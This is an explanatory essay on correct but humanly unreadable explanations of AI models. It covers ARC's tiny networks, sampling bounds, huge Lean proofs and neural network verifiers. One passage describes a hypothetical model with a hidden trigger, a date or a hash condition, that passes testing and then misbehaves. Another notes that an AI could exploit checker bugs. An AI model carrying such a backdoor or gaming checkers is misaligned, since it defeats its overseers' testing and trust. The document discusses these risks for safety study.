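# Explanations of AI models that are correct but too large for people to check

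## When a correct explanation is too large to read

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends almost entirely on numbers called weights. Programmers write the arithmetic and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs score well on examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, points out that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. No designer's plan explains why a network gives the answers it gives, so researchers have to work out the reason from the finished weights, and a complete explanation may be as large as the network itself.

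### What there is to explain

Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes a new list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Between layers, most networks also apply a fixed nonlinear function to each number. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Different inputs therefore set different activations to zero, which lets the network process those inputs differently. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

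The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. ARC's researchers built one of them by hand, with ten weights. It reads two numbers, x and then y, and must output the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. After it reads x, its activations are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). After it reads y, the weights combine these activations with y to give ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The last layer turns them into two scores, y − x for the first position and x − y for the second, and the higher score wins. If y is larger, the first position wins, which is correct. This is a complete explanation of the network, which amounts to a subtraction.

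A trained network of the same shape gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong, because some coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in two thousand. To explain its accuracy, the researchers divided the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. No ReLU switches on or off within a wedge, so the network reduces to a linear formula there, and they could examine all six formulas individually. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so a region-by-region account of a much deeper network would be far longer than the list of its weights.

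The largest of these networks that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but do not yet fully understand it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A person reading one weight per second would need about 89,000 years to read them all. Only about 104 billion are used in any one run, and reading those would take about 3,300 years.

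(In one sense nobody needs an explanation at all, since the weights and the arithmetic already describe the network completely, and running them reproduces every output. What they don't supply is a reason to believe any particular *claim* about the network, meaning a precise statement such as "accuracy is at least 95% on these inputs". A *full account* is an explanation that supplies the reason and has no gaps.)

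How short a full account can be depends on how much regularity the weights contain. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to argue that good explanations answer a "why" question and compress what they explain by exploiting regularities. The ten-weight network compresses to one subtraction because its weights follow a pattern. A random string, by contrast, has no description shorter than itself, as Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes in discussing what "structure" might mean. Trained weights presumably lie somewhere between, with some pattern and some accident, and a full account has to include the accidents that affect the claim.

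In *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC researcher Eric Neyman accepts that an explanation of a network may be too large for a person to read. It would be written in some formal language, could be as large as the network, and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". Even an explanation that counts as "short" in this plan may be a constant multiple of the number of weights in size. An algorithm, rather than a person, would read it and compute, for example, how often the network fails. Most work in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks into algorithms, aims instead at a partial understanding that a human can hold. Neyman's expectation is about networks in general, and no theorem backs it. The struggle to explain a network with 432 weights is consistent with it, but failing to find a short explanation is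 weak evidence that none exists.

### Correct, cheap to check, understood

A textbook proof usually has three properties at once. An explanation that nobody will read can have some of them without the others, so it matters which ones people lose.

An account of a model can be correct but useless. Suppose someone states a network's exact accuracy on all sequences of twenty symbols from an alphabet of 64. There are about 10^36 such sequences, too many to test one by one. Even if the figure is right, nobody can confirm it or learn anything from it without the reasoning behind it.

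A claim can be easy to check and still be false. For example, a single pair of numbers on which the trained ten-weight network errs disproves the claim that it never errs. Confirming the error takes a few multiplications and doesn't require knowing what causes it.

People can also be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall that two research teams produced apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task, but the mechanisms contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. People who believe a wrong explanation have only a feeling of understanding, which they find hard to distinguish from actual understanding.

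For large networks, the most important case is a correct account that a machine can check but no person understands. Mathematics now has an example. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. A day later, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood it.

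### What a check consists of

Any check needs a claim, an account and a checker, and the same case shows all three. The claim was the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement before the proof appeared, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the argument, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was the same statement. The account was the proof's own library of 175,187 files. The *checker* was a small program that confirms each step of a finished proof without searching for anything. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several checkers, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

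That leaves the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the check to be valid. Here it contains the wording of the claim, the hardware, the checker and the three standard axioms that Sutherland found the proof rests on. Several people had independently written checkers in different programming languages, which shrinks the trusted base because a bug would have to occur in all of them to let a false proof through.

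When a proof is about a neural network, the wording of the claim is often the weakest part. "Accuracy is at least 95%" is easy to state when every input has a known right answer, but Mathlib has no vetted definition of a harmful output. Neyman considers using a second program, built from existing AI models, to label each output of the first as catastrophic or not. If the first model is more capable, it may produce catastrophic outputs that the second labels as fine. The labelling program then belongs to the trusted base, because even a flawless proof that the label "catastrophic" never appears would not rule out catastrophic outputs that the program mislabels.

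### Two ways to shorten an account

Some explanations can be shortened without losing information. For example, replacing ten weights with "it subtracts" doesn't change what one can conclude. But a short, lossless description can still be useless to someone checking the model. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that trained only by playing against itself. The rules of some board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so in principle a short program describes it completely. However, one would have to repeat the training to learn anything from that description.

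Other ways of shortening an explanation give up some *tightness*, the closeness of a proved bound to the true value. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved accuracy bounds for small networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Trying every input took about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gave the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof about four million times shorter guaranteed only 95.31%, which is correct but less tight. The loosest bounds are *vacuous*. For example, "accuracy is at least 0%" needs no proof and rules nothing out.

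### The baseline: run the model and count

Running a network on randomly drawn inputs and counting the failures provides evidence about the network without explaining how it works. This requires no access to the weights, and the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the size of the network. A more elaborate method is worth using only if its advantages over random testing justify the extra work.

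Suppose N runs produce no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. The largest p still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/N.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains to people who monitor drug safety that if no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, the risk of it may still be as high as 3 divided by the number of patients.

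With N = 10,000, passing every test bounds the failure rate at 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. That bound is useful for many purposes, but it does not rule out rarer failures. The trained ten-weight network, which has an error rate of one in 13,000, would pass all 10,000 random tests about 46% of the time.

Bringing the bound down to one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. A test of 10,000 runs has one chance in 100,000 of encountering a failure that rare. Long before language models, Butler and Finelli studied this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems such as flight controls, where the required failure probability can be one in a billion per ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single system under test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure,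 and 10,000 systems tested side by side would need 114 years. A language model is easier to test than an aircraft because it is easy to copy and a run can be short, so three billion runs may be feasible, though expensive. Lowering the bound by another factor of ten would still take ten times as many runs.

A deeper weakness is that the 3/N rule holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, however many runs there are. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, gives the example of a model that contains a test for whether the year is 2032. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until the test comes out positive, and then it does something completely different. Every run in 2026 passes, and the resulting bound is true of inputs from 2026, but in 2032 the failure rate goes from roughly zero to roughly one.

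Testers can try to fake the date, but changing the dates on a pile of newspaper articles leaves other details inconsistent, and a capable model may notice. A trigger based on a hash function is even harder to test for. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If a model misbehaves only on inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros, no tester can expect to find one by searching. Someone examining the weights might still find the branch that checks for the trigger and remove it. Hilton presents this as a hope, and it is the main reason to want an explanation even when nobody can read it.

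Sampling assumes that a model behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have a rule never to make this assumption. They conjecture that estimates deduced from a network's structure can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, which they call the "matching sampling principle". Sampling is still a strong baseline, and ARC would consider even matching it on the 432-weight network a major breakthrough.

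The alternatives to reading a full explanation involve different trade-offs. A proof covers every input in the claim, and a small program can often confirm it, but its length tends to grow steeply with the size of the network unless someone understands the network well enough to shorten it. A heuristic estimate is less certain but applies more widely. It starts from the assumption that there is no hidden structure and is revised when someone points some out. Randomised checks cover a few unpredictable parts of a long computation. In adversarial checks, capable parties try to expose each other's errors to a weaker judge. In experiments, researchers alter one part of a network and measure how its output changes.

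## Very long proofs in mathematics: machine checking and later shortening

Mathematicians have argued for fifty years about whether to accept a proof that nobody can read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that if some map needed five colours, a smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that a smallest such map can't contain any of them, in a calculation that took more than a thousand hours and that nobody could redo by hand.

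In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it step by step and see that the conclusion follows. Accepting Appel and Haken's result meant trusting a report that a machine had run a program and printed a certain output, which is closer to experimental evidence. Tymoczko argued that calling the result a theorem changed the meaning of "proof", though he didn't think the result was false.

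Later computer proofs were even harder for people to survey. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can colour the whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. A single list of colours shows that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but proving it impossible for the numbers up to 7,825 meant ruling out about 10^2355 colourings. Their program split the problem into about a million parts and eliminated each by logical deduction. The proof filled about 200 terabytes. They stored a 68-gigabyte certificate, from which anyone with enough computing time can regenerate the proof and check it. The proof is correct and a machine can check it, but it doesn't help people understand why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

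### How Lean narrows what people have to trust

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a *type*, which is roughly a specification, and a proof is an expression that meets it. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The author, human or AI, writes source code that leaves out many details. A large program called the *elaborator* fills them in to produce a complete expression. Lean's own checker, the *kernel*, then confirms that the expression has the right type.

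Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the kernel as the small trusted component that every proof has to pass. The kernel should reject a proof if its author or the elaborator makes a mistake, so neither has to be trusted. Lean's underlying logic does have to be trusted, but it is the least worrying part of the trusted base. Earlier work had shown that this logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, extended with infinitely many very large infinite sets, is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove the stronger result that Lean and this extended set theory prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

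Until recently, the main obstacle to machine-checking long proofs was labour. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. He also lists the four colour theorem as formalised, so a general-purpose kernel now checks what Appel and Haken used a special-purpose program to check. AI has made formalisation much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

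### The classification of finite simple groups

The largest case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof people had already written. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into *simple* groups, which don't break down further, and the theorem gives a complete list of these. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) and 715 papers and books.

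Mathematicians announced the human proof as complete in 1983, but it had a gap that took a 1,221-page work to close in 2004, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom's agents then found 34 significant errors in the literature, which specialists had written for one another. The most serious had survived for forty years in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the steps the classification depends on. That proof relied on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom's team worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that gets around the problem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the original theorem was true all along and only its published proof was wrong.

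### Shortening the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no readable original. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain only the argument for it. Alpöge at first said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge had let the Lean code grow because he had decided he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he expected most of it to prove unnecessary. In his announcement, he had predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately".

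Volunteers first tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this could remove at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. So the proof used nearly all of its parts, even if wastefully. The volunteers also found that the final argument itself makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for it, including established theories that Lean's library lacked.

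Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, some 230 times shorter than the original. Sernau gave only an outline of the method. He expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, simplified it, and packed the result back into definitions. This let him remove redundancy across many files, which is hard to see one file at a time. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which eliminated all the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, an open problem in number theory. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while the new version takes one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the new version's theorem statements are identical to the original ones and that six kernels accept it.

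The length of the first proof found is a poor guide to how short a proof can be, but how much proofs can be shortened varies a lot. Hales mentions a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000, a factor of only 2.5. It's also unclear how far this applies to explanations of neural networks, because trained weights may contain accidental details that no better argument can remove.

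Shortening the proof greatly reduced the work of checking it but made it only somewhat easier to understand. Sernau released a second edition for human readers, with documentation and a guide. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition, so the shortest version is evidently not the clearest. When Sernau posted them, no mathematician had read either edition in full. Scaling down Alpöge's 60,000 pages in proportion gives roughly 300 pages for the compact proof, but that is probably an underestimate. Rubinstein's working guide already has 265 pages, and it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements without proving any of them outright.

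Other attempts at a readable account stop at a similar place. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and finds one hard estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The remaining steps, from that estimate to the hypothesis, are well understood. On December 2, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that builds on Sernau's simplification but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. So people can now follow why the hypothesis would be true if the estimate held, but they still rely on the kernels for the estimate itself.

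### Errors in the checker

Relying on kernels is reasonable only if they reject bad proofs. In July 2026, two kernels accepted a bad one, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it's even, or tripling it and adding one when it's odd, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to how Lean's kernel checked user-defined data types, which can contain other types that take parameters. If a parameter played no part in the data itself, the kernel dropped it during an intermediate step and never checked it. An author could put a malformed expression in that parameter and get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving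 a minimal example.

An independent checker called nanoda should have caught this, since it did inspect the parameter. But the week-old copy that Kumar used had a different bug, which let it accept the malformed expression. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The case for using several checkers assumes that their faults are independent, and an AI that searches for expressions they all accept could make that assumption false.

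Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers an older design in which a program can create theorems only through a few trusted operations, so it doesn't need to store an enormous proof for a second program to read. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem provided some evidence in favor of independent checkers. An AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, these came from a deliberate search for bugs, and nobody had relied on a proof that used them.

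Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own correctness proofs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, but it assumes that set theory is consistent. It is also slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it. A compiler bug could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. However, de Moura writes that the current approach to external checking doesn't scale to libraries of a billion lines, which some Lean users are already proposing.

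Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a fault in a low-level function for cutting up text to make Lean display a nonsensical few-line proof as checked. The fault affected stable releases up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This is one reason to export a finished proof and recheck it with separate programs, as Sutherland did. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

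### Whether a checked proof is enough

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof before anyone could have read it. Hales would presumably be comfortable with that, since he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this an appeal to authority and says he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

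The classification of finite simple groups is evidence that machine checking catches more errors than sceptical reading. But Friedman also values sceptical reading because it improves the reader's understanding, which running a proof-checking kernel does not. His example is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one, and so understands lines and circles better.

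In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that an opaque proof may have an equivalent form that people can understand. He proposes size as a rough measure, counting only what a proof adds to a library of familiar concepts. An AI can make a proof needlessly hard to read by repeatedly using a pattern without naming it. Sernau's work partly supports this. Repacking the proof removed most of it and gave Holtz something to build on, but it hasn't yet produced an argument that a person can follow to the end.

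When a machine checks a formal proof and people read an ordinary paper about it, the two may contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version and found that they don't correspond. An AI translating a paper into Lean succeeds when Lean's proof-checking kernel accepts the result, so it can change the argument along the way. The Lean proof still establishes its own statement, but it provides no assurance about the paper. Likewise, checking an explanation of a neural network would provide no assurance about a readable summary of it.

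### Whether the statement is the right one

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London runs the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid. Computers can do most of the work on the last three, though they sometimes need to be powerful. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

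A person has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena shows a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and a = b = c = 0 is a solution. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is easier to miss. Of about 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

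Some theorem statements are themselves too long to check at a glance. Understanding what Axiom proved about finite simple groups requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence against many possible mistakes, because if the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false. But it wouldn't reveal a definition so loose that it includes every group, since the theorem would then be true but trivial.

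Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but there is no such agreement about what "this model is safe" means. Someone has to decide which inputs to consider, which outputs count as harmful and how many failures to tolerate, and different choices give different claims. Mistakes in those choices are also less likely to make a proof fail. A definition of harm that leaves out some kind of harm, for example, gives a weaker claim, which is easier to prove.

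## Proving properties of small neural networks by covering every case

For some small networks, a computer can prove a claim that people have stated precisely, without any insight into how the network works. The claim usually has the form "for every input in this region, the output stays within these limits". A *solver*, which most papers call a neural network verifier, is a large program that searches for either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the claim is false. The region contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so the solver divides it into a finite number of cases in which the network behaves simply.

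A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Fixing which ReLUs are on makes the output a linear formula, as in each of the six wedges of ARC's trained ten-weight network. Finding the largest value of a linear formula in a region with flat sides is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables.

The difficulty is the number of cases. A ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the region adds no cases. Every other ReLU can double the number, so k undecided ReLUs give up to 2^k cases. Ten give up to about a thousand, but 50 give up to about 10^15, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases per second. Solvers therefore try to rule out many cases at once by computing bounds.

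### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

p = ReLU(x + y), q = ReLU(x − y), output = p + q.

The claim is that the output never exceeds 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation is to track the smallest and largest possible values of each number. Since x + y lies between −2 and 2, p lies between 0 and 2, and the same goes for q, so the output lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The method treats p and q as if they could both be 2 at once, but they depend on the same y, and p reaches 2 only when y = 1 while q reaches 2 only when y = −1.

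A *linear relaxation* keeps some of that information. It replaces the bent graph of an undecided ReLU with a triangle that contains it. If the ReLU's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output z satisfies three inequalities, which Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, calls the standard convex outer envelope:

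z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the last inequality gives p ≤ (x + y + 2)/2 and q ≤ (x − y + 2)/2. Adding these cancels y, so the output is at most x + 2, which is at most 3. This is tighter than 4 but still not enough. The triangles can't give a tighter bound, because at x = 1 and y = 0 they allow p and q to be 1.5 each, whereas in the real network they are 1 each.

So the solver has to split into cases. If the first ReLU is off, p = 0 and the output is q, which is at most 2, so this case is settled without splitting on the second ReLU. If the first ReLU is on, p = x + y, and relaxing the second one gives a bound of 3 again, so the solver splits once more. With the second ReLU off, the output is x + y, which is at most 2. With it on, the output is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is also at most 2. The output is at most 2 in every case, which proves the claim.

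This took three cases instead of four. In a larger network, closing a branch early can eliminate billions of cases. Computing bounds, splitting where they are too loose and computing them again is called *branch and bound*.

### How solvers developed

In early 2017, existing dedicated solvers could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Its solver treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs one violation at a time, though a repair can cause new violations elsewhere. It splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. On eight simple test problems, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three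 and ran out of time on the others after four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

Its successor, Marabou, is still in use. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a program for solving logic puzzles so that, when a set of on/off choices leads to a contradiction, the solver can identify which choices caused it and avoid that combination from then on.

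A second family of solvers pushes bounds through the network one layer at a time and seldom needs to solve a full linear program. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph of a ReLU, so the solver can use such a line as a lower bound and adjust the slope to tighten the final bound. If the result still isn't tight enough, the solver splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases and computes new bounds for each case with that condition included.

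Abstract interpretation, a third family of methods, comes from the analysis of ordinary software. For each layer, the solver computes a geometric shape large enough to contain every value the layer could produce. The shape is often a zonotope, a many-sided solid whose opposite faces are parallel. If the final shape contains no forbidden output, the claim holds. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, works this way. It splits the input region on small problems and individual ReLUs on larger networks.

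Solvers can also simplify the network itself. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how to merge neurons that have similar bounds and add an interval that covers the resulting error. Any claim that holds for the smaller network then also holds for the original. If the smaller network has a counterexample that doesn't work on the original, the solver restores some detail and tries again.

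### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding out whether one exists is as hard as solving any problem in a large class. That class includes 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Any 3-SAT problem can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so a solver that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such solver exists.

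A false claim always has a short refutation, which is the counterexample, but a true claim may have no short proof. The only proof a solver can find may be an exponentially long list of cases.

But the theorem is about the worst case over all networks and properties, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. In practice, Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds settled the rest. Even puzzles from the hard class can be manageable when they are small. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four solvers answered all of them.

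### Aircraft collision avoidance

The first realistic success was with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. It receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out failures between the simulated points.

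One property that Katz and colleagues tested is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which it was tested. A harder property to prove was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (a low score means good advice). Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on four others.

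Those 41 proofs took four and a half days of computing and about 1.5 million splits, an average of 37,000 per network. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 10^90 cases, so bounds eliminated almost all of them. Still, nobody would learn much about why the network behaves properly from reading 37,000 cases.

Solvers have since become much faster. The standard ACAS Xu set has 186 cases, and in 2026 three solvers solved all of them, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. The property holds in 139 of the 186 cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic solver that computes bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of these, so most of the proofs needed more than a single pass of computing bounds.

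### The yearly competition

The 2026 results come from VNN-COMP, a competition in which the organisers run every solver on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won in 2025 by settling 2,575 cases across 16 benchmarks. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 cases. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 cases (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

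The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Claim | Time limit per case | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is suitable throughout a range of encounters | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Label stays the same across a box of sentence vectors | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Image label survives changes to one, some or all pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
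| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Image label survives small changes to all pixels | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Image label survives small changes to all pixels | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Image label survives small changes to all pixels | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

These shares depend heavily on the choice of cases. For the last three benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a simple bound computation could settle, so the solver would do better on randomly chosen images.

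The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The solver settled every case for a network with 138 million weights, but little more than 60% for networks with fewer than 80,000. Difficulty depends more on how many nonlinear steps remain undecided across the input region, and on how loosely the solver has to bound them. If only a few pixels of an image can change, most ReLUs in even a very large network probably stay either on or off.

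### Attention and large models

The small networks that were so hard to verify are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their attention layers calculate from the input how much each part of it should influence the others, then multiply these amounts by other values that also depend on the input. They also use exponentials and division to turn scores into proportions. Fixing every ReLU as on or off doesn't make these operations linear, so it no longer reduces the problem to linear programs. The solver has to bound the curved functions between straight lines, and it can tighten those bounds only by splitting the functions' ranges into smaller pieces.

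The vision transformers in the competition were simplified, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with a component that is easier to verify. Each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of the 200 cases.

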